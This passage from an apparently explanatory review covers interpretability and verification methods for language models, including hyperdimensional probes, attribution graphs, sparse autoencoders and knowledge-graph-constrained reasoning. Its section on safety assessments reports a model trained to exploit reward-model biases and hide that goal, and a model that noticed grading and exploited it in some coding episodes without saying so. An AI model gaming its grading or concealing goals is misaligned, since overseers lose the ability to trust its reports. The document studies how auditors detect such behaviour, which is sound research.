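So the right baseline for the real encoders is 75%, not 50%. They still did much better, getting 92–94% of entries right. Where the product of "Denmark" and "krone" is −1, the code is −1 regardless of the second pair, "Mexico" and "peso". Where the product is +1, the code depends entirely on the second pair. An encoder that knew only the first pair would therefore also get 75%, so to reach 94% it has to supply the missing word most of the time.

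### Who knows that Mexico goes with peso?

The missing word could come from the language model or from the encoder. The encoder's training target always contains the right answer, even when the language model would have given a wrong one, so the encoder may have learned to detect "Mexico" and a currency in the hidden state and to add "peso" from its own weights.

Bronzini and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by changing the wording for the main tests to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". But they kept the same word pairs, so an encoder that had memorised them could still succeed. Their two control tests don't rule this out either. Retrieval fell to 8% with shuffled hidden states and to 10% when they searched for unrelated concepts. This shows that the encoder needs real information about the prompt, but it would need that information even if it were supplying the answer itself.

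*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a stricter control, which gives words random labels. If an encoder could learn to pair "Mexico" with an arbitrary word like "teapot" just as easily, its success with "peso" would provide little evidence about the language model. Another option is to withhold some pairs from training. The authors acknowledge that they could not measure how well their own precautions worked.

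The same doubt affects the most striking result, the cases in which the probe found no concept at all. Bronzini and colleagues broke these down for Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2. The table sets the average for the two models beside each category's share of the analogies:

| Type of analogy | Share of all analogies | No concept found |
|---|---|---|
| Word formation (agree, agreement) | 30% | 1.0% |
| Verb and grammar forms (seeing, saw) | 27% | 1.8% |
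| Factual knowledge (Galilei, nationality) | 17% | 5.3% |
| Semantic relations (Croatia, Croatian) | 15% | 7.0% |
| Mathematics (80, 160) | 6% | 89.5% |
| Semantic hierarchies (limousine, car) | 5% | 34.8% |

Bronzini and colleagues suggest that mathematics and hierarchies require more abstract reasoning, and that models are rarely exposed to numbers in analogies. This may be right, but these two categories also have the fewest examples, so the encoder was trained least on them. A blank reading could mean that the language model's hidden state contains no answer, or only that the encoder never learned to extract it.

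### Before and after answering a question

In a second study, the researchers trained a new encoder to list the nouns, verbs and adjectives in questions about Wikipedia passages, using bundling but no binding. For Llama 3.1, the encoder reached a similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.24 for shuffled inputs, so its readings are much less precise than those for analogies.

They then read the model's state before and after it answered 10,000 questions. After the model answered, the concepts they found were less similar to the question, by 4.8% overall and by 8.0% when the answer was wrong. In one case, the question was what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from. Before the model answered, the state contained "hydrogen", "solar" and "water". Afterwards "hydrogen" had disappeared, and the model had answered "water and heat" instead of "solar energy and water".

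Bronzini and colleagues suggest that Llama may make errors because it loses focus on the question. The supporting correlation is weak (0.2), and the direction of causation is unclear. The second reading is taken after the model has written its answer, so a wrong answer may simply leave different words in the hidden state. GPT-2's readings moved further from the question, by 13.7%, but no more so when its answers were wrong.

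### Information that a model holds but may not use

Even a perfect encoder would show only that the hidden state contains enough information to work out a concept, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a hidden state can contain information from earlier processing that later layers never use. Testing whether the model uses a concept requires an intervention, which the Hyperdimensional Probe can't make because it translates hidden states into codes but can't translate codes back. The probe's paper states that this rules out causal validation.

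In an appendix, the researchers tried a two-way version with languages as the concepts. They trained a network to turn a hidden state into the symbol for its language and then back into a hidden state. This gave them a direction for each language, so they could remove French from a hidden state and add Spanish. Across the 56 pairings of different languages, the model wrote in the intended language about 64% of the time on average, with results from 20% to 96%. In their example, a French phrase about a place in Utah led to a Spanish sentence about a village on the Costa del Sol, so the edit changed the subject as well as the language. The test shows that hypervector symbols can be connected to behaviour, but not that the analogy codes are, since those came from a different encoder and contain bound pairs.

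Two experiments from 2026 show how much the information a probe reads from a model can differ from the information the model uses. In the first, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts from Gemma 2 9B's hidden state whether a statement is true. They split the hidden state into features and ranked them twice, by how strongly the probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 shared features changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

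The researchers instructed the model to answer wrongly, then removed the shared features that it used. This mostly changed its answers from "True" to "False", whatever the facts were. It did not make the model more truthful, so these features did not simply turn honesty on or off.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters through training. After 1,000 training steps, a probe could already read the relevant variable almost perfectly in every model. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, however, pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had no more effect on the answer than a random push of the same size. The edit was deliberately simple and made at one place in the network. Xun acknowledges that the models may use the information along some other direction, but then the probe's direction is a poor guide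 to how they use it.

### Replacing a model's states with symbolic codes

A stronger test translates in the other direction, from symbols to hidden states. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) wrote a formula that builds a hidden state from pairs of words and positions, such as "doctor" as subject. The formula represents each word and each position as a list of numbers, and binds a pair by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, instead of multiplying only the matching entries. It then adds up the bound pairs and transforms the result to match the hidden state's shape. The researchers fitted the formula to the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar.

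When they replaced the model's states for the input with the formula's output, at every layer, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They then edited single pairs. Changing 3 to 8 in the states for "−2 + 3 × −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 98% of the time. They could also move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in a sentence. Across 31 types of edit, the model responded as intended in 90% of cases. These results are direct evidence of faithfulness, and there is no such evidence for the Hyperdimensional Probe.

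McCoy and colleagues also ran the control that would have helped with "peso". In separate experiments on smaller networks and on how language models encode whole sentences, they fitted the formula without some combinations of word and position. In most cases the formula still performed well above chance on the withheld combinations, so it had not merely memorised pairs.

The method is far from a general audit tool. People have to guess in advance which positions matter for a task, the inputs are short and follow templates, and the work on GPT-OSS took over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The formula also leaves a residual. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026), similar formulas explained over 60% of the variation in three language models' states for simple sentences. The residual may not matter for repeating the sentence, but it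 could matter for something an overseer cares about. Zhang and McCoy also show that an ordinary linear probe is mathematically equivalent to unbinding, so describing a probe in hypervector terms doesn't by itself give better evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds.

### Letting the algebra do the reasoning

Hypervectors can also replace part of a system's reasoning instead of describing it. In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2023) built such a system for an intelligence test in which the solver must find the missing picture in a grid. A neural network turns the pictures into hypervectors, and operations on them work out the pattern.

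Binding can do arithmetic if the number n is represented by n copies of a base hypervector bound together. Binding the codes for 2 and 3 then gives the code for 5. The entries can't be +1 and −1 here, because binding such a list to itself gives a list of all 1s. A rule such as "the third picture has as many shapes as the first two together" becomes a single operation that a person can check.

The system answered 87.7% of the puzzles correctly on one standard dataset and 88.1% on another, and its reasoning step was about 100 times faster than in earlier neurosymbolic systems. The algebra produces the answer, so the system must use it. The remaining uncertainty is about the network that processes the pictures. The researchers trained the system end to end, so it could learn reasoning shortcuts, as the driving model did.

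Small classifiers can consist almost entirely of hypervectors. A simple one bundles the training examples of each class into one hypervector and assigns a new input to the class whose hypervector is most similar. *D2H-AD* (2026) applies this approach to anomaly detection and points out that people can trace such decisions through the vector operations. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) uses watermarks to establish who owns a classifier, a form of assurance that does not cover safe behaviour.

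*Holographic Invariant Storage* (Scrivens, 2026) proposes a "safety contract", the most direct attempt to turn the algebra into a safety guarantee for language models. Long conversations can make a model drift from its original instructions. Scrivens binds the code for a safety instruction to a key, mixes the result with a code for the conversation, and recovers the instruction by unbinding. For any conversation whose code is unrelated to the instruction's, the recovered code has an expected similarity to the original of 0.707 if ties in the mix are set to 0, or 0.5 if they are broken randomly. The system then puts the instruction's text back into the conversation.

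The mathematics is sound, but its guarantees add little to what the system already has. The system keeps a clean copy of the code and the key, from which it could recover the instruction exactly, and it adds the noise itself. Scrivens anticipates the objection that one could just store the text, and replies that the code also measures drift and lets engineers calculate how many instructions fit. He also says that nothing guarantees the model will obey. In a pilot with four small models, reinserting the instruction seemed to help the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The method did not clearly beat a timer that reinserted the instruction equally often. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave safe replies at least 99.3% of the time with or without reinsertion.

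## Feature graphs extracted from frontier language models

The Hyperdimensional Probe tests for symbols that researchers chose in advance. Nobody has a full list of the concepts a frontier model uses, so researchers usually train a second network to find them. The most ambitious work of this kind comes from Anthropic, which in March 2025 published graphs that trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight model at the time, arrives at particular answers.

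### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature network described in the opening section, rebuilds a hidden state h from a list of feature activations z:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Each feature has a fixed direction d, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and b is a constant. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while penalising feature activity or limiting the number of active features.

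Suppose the state is (3, 4) and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network can rebuild the state from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. If the penalty equals the total activation, it is 7 for the first description and 5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope the sparsest description also consists of the model's own concepts, but the training objective does not ensure this.

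An autoencoder describes a model's internal state but not how the model computed it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore used transcoders, which predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so that the transcoders' features can replace the neurons. In their version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one, which shortens the chains of features that people have to follow. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Haiku.

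Ameisen and colleagues named features based on the texts that activate them and the words they promote. They found names written by people more reliable than automatic ones, but people also made mistakes. There are only 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could see exactly which of these activated each feature. They found many errors in the names they had based on samples of text. For example, one feature represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they had thought it meant that the sum ends in 5. They expect worse errors with features related to refusing requests, for which no complete list of cases exists.

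### Building a graph for one prompt

A replacement model substitutes transcoder features for all the neurons and keeps the original attention heads. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. By the bound in the opening section, even with a perfect proof that the replacement meets a specification, the original could still violate it on half of such prompts. Haiku's transcoder was less accurate, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with the 18-layer model's 11.5%.

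The researchers therefore build a separate replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and fix the attention weights and normalisation at the values the original model used. This local replacement produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. As with the exact sum in Steerling-8B, the match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

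Once these quantities are fixed, the total input to a feature is a simple sum. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. An edge from node s to node t has the value

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. Take a feature that promotes the word "Austin", with invented numbers. A "Texas" feature with activation 2 and connection strength 1.5 adds 3 to its input. A "say a capital" feature adds 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the error terms add 1. The total is 6, and the graph explains 5 of it.

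Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They then group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

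The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and these two groups together activate "say Austin". There are also direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". To check the two-step route, the researchers changed groups of features inside Haiku itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and Haiku names another state's capital |
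| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. Replacing the "Texas" features with those for a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

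These results are much better evidence of faithfulness than the graph alone, especially because the researchers named and grouped the features before running the tests. But the tests are coarse. Setting a group of features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because with attention fixed, changing a feature has to affect the features it connects to directly. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

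Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In the 18-layer model, the local replacement predicted the direction of an effect fairly well one layer after the change (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but its errors grew over the following layers. A graph is therefore least reliable for long chains of reasoning.

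### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from this quarter. Even for these prompts, a trained person needs an hour or two to understand one graph, not counting follow-up tests.

One reason for the failures is the error terms, which feed into other nodes but whose own causes the graph does not explain. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In the graph for this prompt, 61% of the influence on the answer traces back to words in the prompt, and the rest traces back to error terms.

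Unusual text makes this worse. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for oversight because attackers write unusual prompts on purpose.

The graphs also take the attention weights as given. When Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking option B as correct, but did not show how the model identified B as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention weights through pairs of features and add these explanations to the graphs. The method doesn't remove the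 graphs' error terms.

Other researchers can test the method on open models with tools Anthropic released in May 2025. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. Outsiders cannot repeat the Haiku experiments without access to the model's weights.

### Whether the features belong to the model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Among autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. This casts doubt on whether autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, because retraining should then find the same ones. An auditor who finds no "deception" feature might therefore have found one with a different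 random seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features were either stable, reappearing nearly always, or unstable, reappearing almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

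The unstable features were not just noise, because as a group they covered much the same part of the space of hidden states in every run, though each run divided it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new autoencoder from stable features pooled across runs, without losing accuracy. These results are reassuring about what the model does most of the time, but less so for an overseer looking for rare behaviour, because the unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones.

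*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that the usual tests may not distinguish good features from bad ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these states, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best found 43%.

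Real models come with no list of true features, so for these they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose features were partly random. The main comparison used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Test (higher is better) | Trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the hidden state | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its name | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
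| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches come mostly from a baseline that is only partly random. It let each feature's direction move from its random starting point as long as its cosine similarity to that starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with another, learned direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the rebuilding score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Fully frozen directions still matched the trained autoencoder at detecting concepts in one setting, so a good result on that test establishes little.

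Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves. They did not test transcoders, so the figures don't carry over directly to Anthropic's graphs. But the editing test resembles the Dallas experiment. It changes a few features so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still treats French as the language of Paris. If partly random features can pass this test, replacing "Texas" with "California" is good evidence that Haiku represents the state as a separate step, but weaker evidence that the "Texas" features are the units it computes with.

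### Training a model with few connections

Developers can train a model to be sparse instead of searching for features in a finished one. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described transformers trained with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They removed everything that a given task did not need and examined the remaining circuit.

One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses five entries of the hidden state, two neurons, and two channels in one attention head. The neurons detect the quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and the attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and removing it makes the model fail. Across the tasks tested, circuits in the sparse models were about 16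 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar language-modelling loss.

Strong sparsity can make training harder and limit what a model can express, as Gao and colleagues note in their survey. The OpenAI researchers estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and they had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, but those results were preliminary. For now, an overseer of a frontier model can study these small models to see what a clear explanation looks like, but cannot get such an explanation of the model in use.

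### Training a model to describe another

Reading features one by one is slow, so Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a language model to do it. An encoder turns the hidden states of a subject model, here Llama 3.1 8B, into a short list of concepts, at most 16 of a possible 32,768 per token. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra weights, receives only this list and a question about the subject model. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its list has to be useful for many different questions.

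The first stage of training needs no labelled concepts. The researchers split web text into passages of 48 tokens. The subject model reads the first 32, the encoder summarises its states for the last 16 of those, and the decoder predicts the remaining 16 tokens of the passage from that summary. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status. On gender and age, which were left out of this training, the decoder did about as well as a similar system that reads the full hidden states.

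The encoder's list of concepts makes the decoder's answers easier to check. When Llama refused a harmful request, it typically cited the user's safety, whereas the decoder cited legal liability. The list included concepts related to liability. This is a useful lead for an auditor, but as with the Hyperdimensional Probe, Llama may not have used those concepts, and the decoder may have supplied the reason from its own knowledge.

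The concept labels can be misleading too. In one example, the decoder had to determine whether the model assumed that its user was male, and the labels of the relevant concepts referred to the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder can use such a concept, but a person reading the list might well not realize that it indicates a male user. More training has not solved this so far. The interpretability scores levelled off after about 100 million tokens, and ordinary autoencoders with 50 active features overtook the encoder.

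### Feature tools in safety assessments

In an early demonstration of feature graphs as an audit tool, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this goal. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and one of their biases favoured recipes with chocolate. Features representing these biases were active whenever the model was in conversation as an assistant. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", although the graph also contained stronger routes to "chocolate" that bypassed them. The test shows that the tools can expose a hidden goal, but the researchers already knew what to look for.

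Anthropic has since used such tools on new models before release and described the results in the models' safety reports, called system cards. In its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with attribution graphs, autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, it trained an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of these methods, the features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic selected the features that mattered to the output using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter it.

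Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a system card from June 2026. According to a summary of the card by the company Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic examined training episodes from coding tasks that tempt models to game their grading. The model showed signs of awareness that it was being graded in about 24% of these episodes, and it actively exploited this in 6%. It almost never mentioned the grading in its written reasoning, so only the interpretability tools revealed this awareness. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example through extra hedging, but not the code itself.

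This is valuable audit evidence because people who read only the model's text would have missed it. The percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on features or other signals that people have interpreted as "being graded", and some of these might respond to any code that contains tests. They also omit any episodes in which the model was aware of the grading but the tools failed to detect it.

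Anthropic's overall conclusions rest on much more than these tools. Anthropic relied mainly on tests to judge Mythos 5 roughly comparable in behaviour to Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. In a separate risk report on Opus 4.6, which also covers monitoring and the security of the model's weights, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model sabotaging human efforts was "very low but not negligible". These are reasoned judgements about risk, not claims that a model will behave acceptably on every input. No feature graph could support such a claim, since each graph describes one prompt and contains error terms.

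A clean result should reassure an overseer less if the tools often miss real problems. Lindsey and colleagues thought in 2025 that their method would quite probably miss important computations, so finding nothing would justify only "a very modest update" towards believing a model safe. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the tools would find such a goal half the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance only to about 5%. Developers could measure the detection rate by planting hidden goals in many models and asking auditors who don't know about them to search. A goal that arises by accident in training may be harder to find than a planted one, so the true rate could be lower.

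## Restricting answers to paths in a knowledge graph

Unlike a feature graph, which describes what happens inside a model, a knowledge graph is a set of facts about the world. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (San Francisco Giants, plays at, Oracle Park). In a welding project described in Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, for example, one fact links porosity in a weld to excessive travel speed. If a language model justifies its answers with such facts, anyone can look them up.

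The usual approach is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant facts and adds them to the prompt. The model can still ignore or misquote them. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) cite an analysis that put hallucination errors at 33% for RoG, a leading retrieval system. Their method, GCR, prevents a model from writing a path that is not in the graph.

### How the prefix tree works

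Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, discuss a question that takes two steps: when did the baseball team whose mascot is Lou Seal last win the World Series? Suppose the graph contains six facts:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Lou Seal | mascot of | San Francisco Giants |
| Lou Seal | species | seal |
| San Francisco Giants | won | 2012 World Series |
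| San Francisco Giants | won | 2014 World Series |
| San Francisco Giants | plays at | Oracle Park |
| Oakland Athletics | won | 1989 World Series |

GCR starts from Lou Seal and collects all five paths of one or two steps. One stops at the Giants, one stops at "seal", and three continue from the Giants to 2012, 2014 or Oracle Park. No path from Lou Seal reaches the Oakland fact.

GCR then splits the text of each path into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, in which paths with the same beginning share a branch. A language model, here called the path model, writes a path one token at a time. At each step, GCR sets the probability of every token that does not continue a stored path to 0. After "Lou Seal → mascot of →", the model might give "Oakland" a probability of 50% and "San" 30%. No stored path continues with "Oakland", so the model has to write "San".

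When the path is complete, GCR lifts the restriction and the path model generates an answer. GCR passes the ten most probable path-answer pairs to a general model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, which writes the final answer. In the example, the general model receives one path ending in 2012 and another ending in 2014, and must infer that "last" means 2014.

### Question-answering results

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 210,000 examples to serve as the path model. They tested GCR on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions about facts in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. WebQSP's questions are mostly simpler than CWQ's. The table gives the share of questions for which the output included at least one correct answer.

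| System | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without the graph | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| Best earlier system on each dataset | 90.7% | 69.5% |
| GCR with ChatGPT | 92.6% | 72.7% |
| GCR with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2% | 75.8% |

The path model's training matters a great deal. When Luo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning, the prefix tree still ensured that every path existed in the graph, but the score on WebQSP fell to 28%. ChatGPT scored more than twice as high with no graph, so real but irrelevant paths probably misled it.

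GCR also does worse on questions that need longer chains. On CWQ, its F1 score (which penalises both missing and wrong answers) was 64.5 for questions that need one step and 43.8 for those that need three or more. The tree holds only paths of up to two steps, because the number of paths grows exponentially with length. If every entity had 100 links, a starting point would have 10,000 two-step paths and 100 million four-step ones. Allowing three or four steps on WebQSP made the answers worse, which Luo and colleagues attribute to noise from the extra paths.

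The benchmarks are unreliable. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, a 2025 review of such benchmarks, reports that only 52% of the answers it sampled from WebQSP and 49% of those from CWQ were correct. The official answers come from Freebase, so a system that reads Freebase can score a point by repeating one of its errors, and the scores measure agreement with the graph better than factual correctness.

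Luo and colleagues also tested GCR on 100 questions from each of three further datasets, without retraining it. One dataset used Freebase again, so only the other two tested GCR on new graphs.

| Dataset and graph | ChatGPT alone | With GCR | GPT-4o-mini alone | With GCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Freebase | 85% | 92% | 89% | 94% |
| Common sense, ConceptNet | 79% | 85% | 91% | 94% |
| Medical exams, a medical graph | 64% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

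GCR improved the score in all six comparisons. But a score on 100 questions can easily shift by three or four points by chance, so the evidence for any single gain is weak, especially in medicine.

### What the guarantee covers

With the prefix tree, 100% of the paths behind correct answers were in the graph. Without it, 48.1% of these paths on CWQ were in the graph and the rest were invented. Luo and colleagues did not count invented paths behind wrong answers.

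The 100% follows from the design and would hold on any dataset, because every step of every path that the path model writes is a fact in the graph from which GCR built the tree. This guarantee depends on the software building and applying the tree correctly but not on the model's weights, which makes it stronger than what most methods offer for a language model. However, it covers only the paths, since the path model's proposed answer and the general model's final answer are both unrestricted text.

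The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the facts in the graph are true. If someone adds the false fact that the Giants won the 2016 World Series, GCR will store it like any other fact, and the system may answer 2016 with a path that passes every check. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that wrong facts in a graph can produce such errors, which are hard to detect without outside evidence.

A real path may still not answer the question. The path "Lou Seal → mascot of → San Francisco Giants → plays at → Oracle Park" contains only true facts, but none of them is about the World Series. GCR made this kind of mistake when asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented. It answered "Queensland" instead of South Brisbane, citing a real path to Queensland, where Bligh held government office.

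Sometimes the answer is right but the path doesn't justify it. Asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, GCR went from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but two people can have a child without being married, and the same two relations could just as well lead back to Ferguson. Luo and colleagues present this as a success, and it is one by their definition, since they call a path faithful if it is in the graph. An auditor would want to know whether the path supports the answer and whether the model used it. (A language model that they asked to rate the paths' logical coherence gave an average of 3.9 out of 5.)

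### Missing facts

A missing fact can be as harmful as a false one. If the 2014 victory is missing from the graph, the only World Series path from Lou Seal leads to 2012, and the system may answer 2012, supported by a path that exists in the graph. In one of GCR's actual failures, the graph did not record who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, and the system answered "Ken Barlow".

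Li and Song prove that no strict rule that depends only on the graph can avoid this problem. If the graph doesn't record whether the Giants won in 2014, it is identical in a world where they won and a world where they didn't. The rule must therefore treat the claim "the Giants won in 2014" the same way in both worlds, so it either rejects the claim where it is true or accepts it where it is false. A better search or a stronger model can't help if the rule still depends only on the graph.

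They also describe a softer rule, which multiplies the probability of each path by e^(−λE), where E measures how poorly the graph supports the path and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives the missing 2014 path a probability of 70% and the recorded 2012 path 30%. With a penalty λE of 0.5 for the missing path and none for the other, the weights become 0.42 and 0.30, so the 2014 path still has 58.6% of the total. GCR's rule corresponds to an infinite penalty, which reduces the 2014 path's weight to zero. The softer rule would lose GCR's guarantee, because it would also keep an invented path with the same probability and lack of support.

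Experiments confirm that gaps in the graph hurt performance, although those described here did not test GCR. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, removed facts that a system could still infer from others. For instance, the graph might no longer record that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother, but still record that they have the same father. All six systems became less likely to find the answers whose direct facts were missing. Systems trained for the task handled the gaps better than those that relied on prompting alone.

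GCR's tree would contain the path from Justin Bieber through his father to Jaxon, so the path model could choose it. A tree limited to two steps would miss longer paths, however. One question asks for the currency of the budget of the film *Annie Hall*, and the remaining evidence is a three-step path through the United States and New York to the dollar.

In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured which missing facts matter most. They tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, removing up to about 30% of the facts supplied with each question. For every system, removing facts close to the answer lowered F1 the most, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing facts close to the subject of the question often made little difference and sometimes helped, apparently because it removed distractions.

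Stronger models did not solve the problem. In the same tests, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 lost 17.0 points when facts near the answer were missing, compared with 21.3 for the 7-billion version. Yet Mistral 7B, which was less accurate than both when given all the facts, lost only 13.3. El Khatib and Difallah (2026) likewise conclude in *Explore-over-Graph*, after testing several language models, that a stronger model alone does not make up for missing evidence. Their system predicts missing links from patterns in the rest of the graph, which improves its answers on incomplete graphs. An overseer would then have to accept that some steps are predictions, not recorded facts.

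These results may not reflect the size of the problem in practice. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* that researchers often simulate gaps in a graph by deleting facts at random, while real gaps are irregular. They instead built a test from real-world knowledge updates, since a graph that was complete last year may lack the recent facts that people ask about.

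### Whether the model used the path

Guo and colleagues require explanations given to auditors to be faithful to the model's computation. A cited path can be real, true and relevant without meeting this requirement, because the model may have reached the answer without the path and then found one that fits.

GCR's results give reason to suspect this. Removing the prefix tree left the share of correct answers on CWQ almost unchanged, although more than half of them came with invented paths. Many answers therefore did not depend on a correct path. In one case without the tree, the model generated a path in which the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, but it correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama. With the tree, the path also led to Mobile. An auditor who saw only this second version would find nothing wrong, but the model might still be answering from memory.

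Zhou and colleagues tested whether the systems relied on memory by replacing the names in the graph with random numbers, so that Barack Obama might become "39". The systems scored consistently higher with the real names, which suggests that they draw on what the language model learned in training. Some of that information may legitimately help in reading the graph, such as the fact that the dollar is a currency, so the whole difference can't be attributed to memorised answers.

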